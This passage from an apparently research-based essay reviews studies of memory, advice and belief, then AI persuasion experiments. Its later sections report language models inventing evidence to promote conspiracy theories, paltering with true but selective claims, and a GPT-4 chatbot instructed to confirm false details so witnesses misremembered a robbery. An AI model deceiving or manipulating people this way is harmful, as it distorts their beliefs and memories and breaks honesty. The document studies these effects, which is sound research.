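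In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 123 people in Ireland, after excluding 63 whose relatives thought they might really have got lost. Participants first wrote down what they remembered of each event. They then discussed the events in two video interviews, a week or two apart, with an interviewer who encouraged them to keep trying ("Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you"). Researchers coding the answers found a false memory in 15% of participants at the written stage, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. Of the 43 people with a false memory at the second interview, 10 had a full memory and 33 a partial one.

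Coders' judgements are only one way of counting, and the answer depends heavily on which way a researcher prefers.

| What counts as success | Rate in the Irish study |
|---|---|
| Coded memory that passes the strictest later criteria | 4% |
| Participant says "I remember it" | 14% |
| Coders find a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Participant says they remember it or believe it happened | 66% |

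The 4% comes from *Lost in the Mall?*, in which Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the transcripts, counting how many of six core details each person recalled. People coded as having false memories explicitly recalled fewer than two on average, and 58% of those with partial memories did not recall being lost. About half described something that might really have happened, such as getting lost in a different shop. *Still Lost in the Mall*, a 2025 reply by Kimberley Wade and others, defended the original conclusion. According to *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025), the reply argues that people build false memories partly out of real fragments, so the strict criteria exclude genuine cases. Szojka and colleagues also point out that coders in both teams often disagreed with each other, which makes the 4% and the 35% less reliable than they look.

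Not all such memories can be of real events that the relatives had forgotten. In a 2002 experiment, 16% of people came to remember shaking hands with Bugs Bunny at Disneyland, but Bugs Bunny is a Warner Bros. character and would not have been there.

Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), a press statement on the reanalysis, reports that false memories are much harder to implant than researchers had claimed. This is fair for vivid memories of whole events. Planting one took a trusted relative, a story that included the right shop, three true stories told with it, and repeated attempts to remember. But the claim doesn't contradict the bottom row of the table, which shows that just over half of the participants said they didn't remember getting lost but believed it had happened. They had reasonably accepted testimony from someone who ought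 to know, which requires no change in memory.

People coded as having false memories also kept some sense that their memory of the mall event was different from their true ones. They rated it 3.2 out of 10 for clarity, compared with 6.1 for true events. When the interviewer revealed that one story was false, 85% of participants correctly identified which one.

### Yield and shift

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which the psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson published in 1984, measures how a person responds to leading questions and pressure in an interview. The examiner reads out a short story and later asks 20 questions about it, 15 of which suggest something the story didn't contain. The yield score is the number of these suggestions the person accepts. The examiner then says firmly that the person has made mistakes and must try to be more accurate, and asks all the questions again. The shift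 score is the number of answers that change. Total suggestibility is the sum of the two scores.

People with poorer memory or lower intelligence tend to score higher. Memory matters more for yield than for shift, because someone who has forgotten the story can't easily spot a false premise. Shift has more to do with how a person handles disapproval, and anxious people tend to change more answers. Because the examiner gives no new information about the story, a high shift score shows sensitivity to pressure and is a poor measure of how well someone weighs evidence.

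Courts have used the scale to judge whether a suspect was likely to give in to questioning. Loftus and colleagues doubt that it is reliable enough for this use. In one experiment, people who fell for misinformation about a video were not especially likely to form false memories in two other laboratory tasks. If suggestibility varies this much from task to task, a score from police-style questioning is a poor predictor of who will believe a friendly chatbot.

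### How much weight people give to advice

In the experiments on memory, people often don't notice that anyone is trying to influence them. Studies of advice make the influence obvious. A participant estimates something, such as the year of a historical event, then sees another person's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers calculate how far the advice moved her:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

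If a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and ends at 118, the weight she gives the advice is (118 − 100)/(160 − 100) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people who received advice moved roughly 30% of the way from their own estimate toward the adviser's, although they would usually have done better to move further. They called this egocentric discounting and attributed it to people knowing the reasons for their own estimates but not the adviser's. Participants noticed the quality of the advice, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

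How much accuracy people lose by discounting advice depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the participant's and adviser's errors are unrelated and each average zero. If *s* is the participant's typical error, *a* is the adviser's, and *w* is the weight she gives the advice, her average squared error is (1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*a*². With an equally accurate adviser, the best weight is 0.5, which halves her squared error. A weight of 0.3 still reduces it by 42%, which is most of the possible benefit.

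If the adviser's typical error is half the participant's, the best weight for her to give the advice rises to 0.8, which reduces her squared error by 80%. If she stays at 0.3, she reduces it by only 49%. Copying the adviser outright would reduce it by 75%, so she would lose little accuracy by following Zagzebski's advice to let an authority replace one's own reasons. Giving advice too little weight does little harm among equals but much more when the adviser is more capable, unless people notice the difference and adjust.

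People adjust how much they rely on advice to some extent. They give more weight to advisers who seem expert or confident, to advice they have paid for, and to advice fairly close to their own first estimate, although confidence and price are poor guides to accuracy. Francesca Gino and Don Moore found that people gave advice too little weight on easy questions and too much on hard ones.

Perhaps few people move 30% of the way toward the advice. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick have shown that people often either keep their own answer unchanged or switch completely to the adviser's, so an average of 30% could come from seven people who ignore the advice and three who copy it.

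Participants in these studies commit to an answer before they see the advice, and the weight they give the advice can't be calculated without that answer. This limits how far the findings apply to most questions people ask a chatbot. The man who asked about verapamil, for example, had no estimate of his own to defend.

### Repeated claims and retracted ones

People are more likely to believe a statement they have come across before. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements, some true and some false, on a seven-point scale in three sessions two weeks apart. Average ratings of the statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of new statements did not rise. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people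 take that ease as a sign of truth.

Repeating a false statement can make it seem truer even to people who know better. Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who knew what a kilt was still gave higher truth ratings to statements such as "A sari is the name of the short, pleated skirts worn by Scots" after repetition. Repetition made such a claim seem somewhat truer to them but fell well short of convincing them. Later work found that people with the relevant knowledge could avoid the effect if they judged a statement's truth when they first met it. Apparently, people often don't consult what they know unless something prompts them to.

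A belief can also keep affecting a person's reasoning after they have accepted that it is false, which is called the continued influence effect. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert studied this in 1994 with a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that someone had left oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction. But when the experimenters asked what might have caused the explosions or the thick smoke, many still referred to the paint and gas.

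The retraction left the story without a cause for the fire. When the messages supplied another one, such as evidence of arson, readers relied much less on the paint and gas. So if the man's pharmacist tells him only that the chatbot was wrong, he may still feel relaxed about taking the two drugs together. It would probably help if the pharmacist also explained how the drugs interact.

Continued influence means that a correction only partly works. For some years, many researchers and journalists believed that corrections could even strengthen the belief they were meant to remove. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this backfire effect in 2010. In their experiment, conservatives who read a mock news article suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction became more convinced of it if the article included a correction.

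Researchers have mostly failed to replicate the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people, choosing subjects on which backfire seemed likely, and on the whole people moved towards the facts. Nyhan later wrote that backfire does not explain why political misperceptions last. A more ordinary explanation is that the benefit of a correction fades and people hear the false claim again. A few people may still react against a correction, but the evidence gives little reason to withhold corrections for fear of strengthening false beliefs.

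### Do people believe first and doubt later?

Daniel Gilbert argued in the early 1990s that understanding a statement involves believing it, at least for a moment. He attributed the idea to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes' view that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. If Gilbert is right, doubt is a second step that takes effort, and a tired or distracted person will keep believing the statement.

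In a 1993 experiment, Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone had people read crime reports in which some statements were printed in red, which the readers knew meant they were false. Some of these statements made the crime sound worse and others made it sound milder. Readers who could concentrate recommended sentences of about seven years after the worse details and six after the milder ones. Readers who also had to watch for digits on the screen recommended about eleven years after the worse details and six after the milder ones, so the damaging statements affected their judgement despite the red print.

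Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues took the opposing view in 2010. They argued that communication would not have lasted if it routinely left listeners worse off, so people must be able to guard against being misinformed, an ability they called epistemic vigilance. Mercier has since argued that people are more stubborn than gullible. He says most attempts at mass persuasion fail, and people's main mistake is rejecting good information that doesn't fit what they already think.

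Egocentric discounting is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's theory that people accept claims by default. If they did, people with no reason to distrust an adviser should move towards the advice, but they stay much closer to their own answer. Gilbert could reply that participants have time to doubt the advice and do, but then his theory predicts little about how far they move. Preschoolers' preference for accurate speakers also fits vigilance better, as does the finding that most participants in the mall study never reported a memory of the event, even when repeatedly encouraged.

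The results of the distraction experiments depended on the material. Uri Hasson and colleagues found that people did not automatically believe a statement when it was informative to learn that it was false. Tobias Richter and colleagues found that people quickly rejected false statements that contradicted something they knew well, even while doing another task. Gilbert's earlier experiments had included invented facts about foreign words, which readers could not check. His theory may therefore describe how people treat claims they know nothing about.

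Other results are harder to explain by vigilance. If people check a source's competence and honesty, the verb in a question should not make them remember glass on a road when there was none. Repetition should not make readers rate a claim they know to be false as more true, since hearing something twice from the same source adds no evidence. Continued influence is even harder to explain, because readers kept reasoning from the paint and gas after receiving a correction that most of them remembered. Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, cite a later study in which false information affected participants' memory and judgement even when nothing distracted them.

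Sperber and Mercier's side can explain some of these results by pointing out that experimenters seem honest and competent, little depends on participants' answers, and familiar statements are usually true. These explanations are reasonable for the misinformation effect and for trivia about unfamiliar subjects. They are weaker for continued influence, in which people keep relying on a claim after its source has withdrawn it.

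Much of the disagreement arises because each side relies on a different kind of message. People resist a claim that is stated openly and conflicts with a view they already hold. They are less careful with a detail inside a question, a sentence they have seen before, or a cause they have already built into a story. A chatbot's answer can contain both kinds. The man might well challenge "verapamil is safe with Paxlovid" if he had heard otherwise, but still accept the assumption that somebody had searched the reports.

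Most of the stubbornness in these experiments comes from people who already have an opinion to compare with the claim. People without one can only judge the claim by who is making it.

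## Experiments in which AI openly argues for a position

A short conversation with an AI model can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, even though they have an opinion to defend and usually some reasons for it. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied 2,190 Americans who each believed such a theory. Participants described the theory, gave their reasons and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model instructed to talk them out of it using facts. Their confidence fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. The rest talked with the model about something else and hardly changed their minds.

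The model could respond to the reasons each person had typed in, whereas a pamphlet about the moon landings has to be written for the average doubter. Other researchers soon adopted the design.

Older experiments gave little reason to expect AI to argue better than people do. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, and AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. But the experiments ranged from AI newscasts to live chats, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive a recent model would be in a long argument.

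### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of such arguments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had each of them talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

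A conversation with GPT-4o raised agreement with its position by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The results may differ because a smaller study can easily miss a three-point difference.

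More powerful models were more persuasive, but only slightly. Across all models, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The trend was clear among open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had further trained in the same way, but unreliable among models that companies had further trained using their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after initial training. On the fitted trend, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain 3.5 points.

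Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models to persuade. Having models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made almost no difference. A second method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models. With this method, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so a campaign could argue effectively without a leading company's best model.

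Tailoring arguments to personal information, which many people have worried AI will do to persuade voters, added only 0.4 points to the persuasive effect in this study. The model was given information such as a person's starting opinion, age and party. But it was already replying to what every participant wrote, so this figure covers only the benefit of knowing more about them beforehand.

The wording of the instructions made more difference. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for models told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Instructions to appeal to the person's moral values, or to use the sympathetic questioning that campaigners call deep canvassing, were less persuasive than the simple instruction. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more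 persuasion.

Asking for more facts also brought more errors. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were rated accurate by fact-checkers. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were rated accurate. Its listeners therefore heard about 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of at most 8 and 2, and had no obvious way to tell which were accurate.

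The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made inaccurate claims slightly more often but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to supply many facts will probably make some up when it runs short of true ones, even if true ones would have worked just as well. They estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out opposed. About 30% of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

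### Arguing about elections

It may be harder to change voters' minds about a candidate than about a policy. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this before the 2024 US presidential election, using chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The American sample was 2,306 people, according to Gizmodo's *Chatbots show promise in swaying voters, researchers find*. After three rounds of messages, support for the chatbot's candidate had risen by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. About a third of that increase remained a month later.

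The chatbots had more effect on people who opposed their candidate than on supporters. Reports differ on which side moved further. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot shifted by 3.9 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives shifts of almost four points for Harris voters and 2.3 for Trump voters.

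Effects were larger in Massachusetts, where conversations about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by 10 points or more. Across these experiments and the British study, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of at least 10 percentage points among opposition voters in many cases. Most Americans had probably heard far more about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics, which would leave a chatbot less to add about the candidates.

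Rand, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but substantially bigger than the effect of traditional campaign advertising. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. That figure is not directly comparable with the American effect, which is a change in candidate ratings. A Trump supporter's rating of Harris could rise from 5 to 9 without changing their vote.

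As in the British study, giving facts was among the strategies that best predicted persuasion. Most of the factual claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. This was true across countries and models, even though the chatbots had instructions to stick to the facts.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

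Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people can persuade as well as AI, a question the evidence above leaves open. Their study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared the two directly in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated one of ten positions on British policy, talked by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the position again. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to provide information.

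The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

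| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The figures in the table pool three experiments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment, AI led by 6.0 points. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. AI also led on all ten issues. Of the participants who began opposed to the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person. AI's lead was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue beforehand, as one would expect if much of its effect came from telling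 people things they didn't know.

A fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference is large, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than signing up for a monthly donation. The conversations were also in text, which may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since much of their skill could depend on voice and presence.

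### Better reasoning or more text?

The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much these differences mattered, first by helping the debaters and then by slowing down the AI.

Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. The new effect of 9.7 points was the highest of any human group but still 4.1 points below the AI's.

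The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. The estimated difference between the slowed AI and the coached debaters was zero, though the true difference could plausibly be up to about 1.7 points in either direction.

The models did no better than well-prepared people when limited to short, slow messages. This counts against the idea that AI phrases things more persuasively at any length, but it doesn't show that the rest of the models' advantage is padding. A 55-word limit leaves little room for explaining an argument or including facts, and few people could produce 300 relevant words on British policy in a second even if they could type that fast. Instantly recalling a great deal of knowledge is a real ability, even if it isn't what people usually mean by reasoning well.

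Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of claims explains most of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much.

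The comparison with the debaters suggests that something besides the number of claims also matters. If 1.6 extra claims was an increase of 54%, the coached debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation. They made fewer than half as many claims as the slowed AI, in fewer exchanges, but had the same effect. They may have chosen better claims or explained them better. The unrestricted AI wrote roughly five times as much per conversation as the slowed version, and its effect was 4.2 points larger. To separate quantity from quality, researchers would need to keep the length and speed of messages the same and vary only the number or quality of the claims.

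Learning many relevant facts can give listeners an excellent reason to change their minds. But like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, they have to allow for how the advocate selected those facts, and the AI could probably have produced 37 claims for the other side. Participants had trouble even with the simpler task of judging accuracy. The share of inaccurate claims they heard was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

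### Arguing for something false

If people can't tell which claims are accurate, a model should be able to argue them into a false belief as easily as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

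The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. It was allowed to invent evidence, so it could manipulate people as well as argue with them. Belief started at 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference between these shifts could be due to chance. If arguing for the theory counts as a rating of 100, people moved about 30% of the way towards the model's position, much as they do with advice from another person. This comparison is loose because the model never gave them a number.

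Arguing for the truth produced large changes in belief more often. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants thought the model that argued for the theory had made stronger arguments and given them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, perhaps because they had chosen theories they half believed and it agreed with them.

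GPT-4o with its safeguards in place produced almost the same results. It argued for the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief in it by 11.9 points.

Costello and colleagues then removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories stayed about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but arguing for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. This was partly because in about 15% of conversations the model no longer argued for the theory, and often began arguing against it as it set out the facts. Even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment, but they followed the preregistered procedure of the previous one and changed only the instruction.

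The remaining effect shows that a model can mislead with mostly true statements. It can emphasise a suggestive detail and leave out the context, which is called paltering. In each of the three experiments, the most accurate quarter of the conversations that argued for a theory still raised belief, by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points respectively. Checking each claim separately would not protect a reader from paltering, because the problem is what the model leaves out.

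Corrections reduced false beliefs more than one would expect from studies of the continued influence of misinformation. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the AI might have used false information. They then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than it had started. But people who pick up a false belief from a chatbot at home will rarely get a correction like this, which came within minutes and answered each claim individually.

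A fourth experiment compared four of the most advanced models available at the time, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
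| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so developers can evidently build a highly capable model that resists this use. The other three models had larger effects than GPT-4o had in the earlier experiments, but they wrote about twice as much, so we can't conclude that their arguments were better. Claude made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini and changed people's beliefs at least as much, which is more evidence that a model can mislead people without lying.

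Participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. When a model argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, the share rose by only about 9 points, and neither model's rise was clearly more than chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, perhaps because being wrong in front of others is embarrassing.

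### Who people think is speaking

The evidence so far suggests that people don't discount arguments they know came from an AI, so warning labels on AI messages may do little to protect them. In 2025, Esther Boissin, Costello and colleagues had a model argue against people's conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, describing it to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. Confidence in the beliefs fell about equally in both groups. In their review of related work, Hackenburg and colleagues also note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

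People in advice studies give more weight to advisers who seem expert, but those advisers usually offered only a number. When a model lays out its evidence, people can judge that too, so they may rely less on who is speaking, including whether the model is labeled an expert.

In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, participants who generally trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued. Frequent users of AI moved less. More educated participants also moved slightly less, while age and political views made no reliable difference. Frequent users may have learned to doubt what chatbots tell them, but they could also differ from others in ways the experiments didn't measure.

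### How long the changes last

Researchers have gone back to participants at different intervals, and the share of the original effect that remained varies widely.

| What the AI argued about | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories people believed (2024) | 2 months | about all |
| British policy (2025, GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| US presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third |
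| British policy (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Claude's advantage in raising donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when participants received a new £1 bonus.

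The conspiracy result is the exception. A plausible but untested explanation is that someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a theory is wrong may have little reason to rely on that evidence again, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about taxes and immigration. The studies also used different models and different kinds of participants, so the topic may not explain the difference.

Even a small lasting effect could matter if people have many such conversations. None of these experiments shows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people become harder to persuade.

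### From paid conversations to ordinary ones

Participants in all these studies were paid and had agreed to a conversation. In the British policy experiments of 2026, the median conversation with a persuader lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, many people whose views could be changed by such a conversation would never start it, or would stop after the first 300-word message. Field experiments, including one that ran for eight weeks, are closer to ordinary use.

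The topics also left room for people to change their minds. For the first conversations in the 2025 British study, Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support so that opinions could shift in either direction. In the 2026 conspiracy study, Costello and colleagues kept only people who had rated their theory between 25 and 75. These results therefore don't show how easily a model could persuade a firm sceptic. They may also be weak evidence about questions on which people have no view, such as whether two drugs are safe together.

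Participants may also have changed their ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. In the election experiments, according to Nature Asia, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. A demand effect doesn't explain the AI's lead over human persuaders well, since both groups of participants did the same task and nobody told them who their partner was. It also can't easily explain changes that last for months. Costello and colleagues argue that a demand effect would have changed the social media posts as much as the beliefs. That argument is weaker, because people might give the rating they think a researcher wants and still refuse to publicly endorse a conspiracy theory.

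The human persuaders were also strangers, with no history to draw on. A man who has gone to the same pharmacist for ten years might believe her short answer over a chatbot's long one.

Participants also heard only one side, apart from the corrections in the conspiracy study. In an election, both campaigns could use equally persuasive models, and voters would also hear from friends and newspapers. Some of the effects would then cancel out. But a person talking alone with a chatbot that argues for one side won't hear the opposing case unless they look for it.

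## Experiments in which AI influences people without arguing

The persuaders in the last section openly took a side. An AI system can also affect what people believe or remember while it seems to be doing something else, such as asking questions or finishing a sentence, and people are less likely to resist a claim when nobody seems to be making it.

### False details in a conversation

Chan and colleagues were the first to show that a conversation with a language model can produce false memories. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store. Fifty of them took a memory test right away. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

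Fifty people answered these questions on a written form and 50 typed their answers to a scripted chatbot. The last 50 talked with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and commented on their answers. Chan and colleagues had instructed it to confirm the false details. If a witness said yes to the camera question, it replied that this was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle, and it praised the witness's attention to detail. When one witness doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, it replied that this didn't match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The witness later reported having seen the tattoo.

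Everyone took the memory test a few minutes later and again after a week. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people accepted.

| Questioning before the test | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is the average number of false details accepted, 1.82, divided by five, though the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users.

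On the first day, the misleading questions alone added about 11 percentage points. Asking them in a chat window added another 5, which could be chance, and the GPT-4 chatbot's comments added about 10 more. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Elizabeth Loftus, who worked on the study, says that giving people feedback about their answers will affect them. A human interviewer who gave the same feedback might have had just as large an effect. Chan and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite an earlier study in which a robot that gave people wrong information influenced their memories about as much as a person did.

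After a week, the GPT-4 group accepted as many false details as on the first day, and Chan and colleagues suggest that memories formed this way may be unusually stable. But people who had answered no misleading questions made more mistakes than on the first day, so the gap between the groups shrank from 26 percentage points to 16.

The GPT-4 group also averaged higher on confidence in false memories, scoring 1.02 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.48 for people who had answered no misleading questions. Part of this gap only reflects the difference in how many people had false memories. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the averages must include zeros from people who had none.

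The test also couldn't show whether someone who later said yes to the tattoo remembered one or took the chatbot's word for it. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, and it claimed to have records. Some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. *The misinformation effect* (2026), which repeated a 1978 experiment, found that such demand effects explained part of the influence of false details, though the influence was robust.

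*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that slipped false points into an ordinary discussion. In the experiment, 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. One group did nothing more. Of the other four groups, one read an honest AI-generated summary of the article, one read a misleading summary, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot, and one discussed it with a misleading chatbot. All participants then judged whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

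People who talked with the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. The effect of the misleading summary is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, it increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

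Hedrih also reports that the misleading chatbot made people less confident in their correct memories. This may be because it contradicted an article they had just read, whereas the police chatbot praised witnesses for agreeing with it. If so, contradicting people can make them less sure of a correct memory even when it doesn't make them sure of anything false.

Both experiments came from the MIT Media Lab, and no other group seems to have repeated either. The lab presents them with a third study of its own, in which AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs roughly doubled false recollections. The nearest independent test is *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), in which 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors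 in the report impaired people's memory of the incident. This supports the finding that false details from an AI system can distort memory, but it doesn't show that conversation makes those details more harmful.

A chatbot's questions can also help witnesses. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam found that people remembered more in a later interview if a chatbot had first taken them through a brief account of what they saw. The harm in the MIT experiments therefore seems to come from the false details and approving comments rather than from the questioning itself.

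### Accurate summaries with a slant

A summary can favour one side even if everything in it is true. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens when someone asks a chatbot about history. The 1,912 American participants read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that demanded more academic representation for ethnic minorities. The researchers chose these events because few people know much about them.

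Some participants read the Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Two other groups read summaries that GPT-4o was told to write with a liberal or a conservative slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

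*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an average of 3.47 after the Wikipedia entries and 3.57 after the neutral request. Daniel Karell told Dolan that this was the difference between a moderate attitude and a slightly liberal one. His description makes the difference sound larger than it is, because the two averages happen to fall on either side of 3.5. The difference is 0.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

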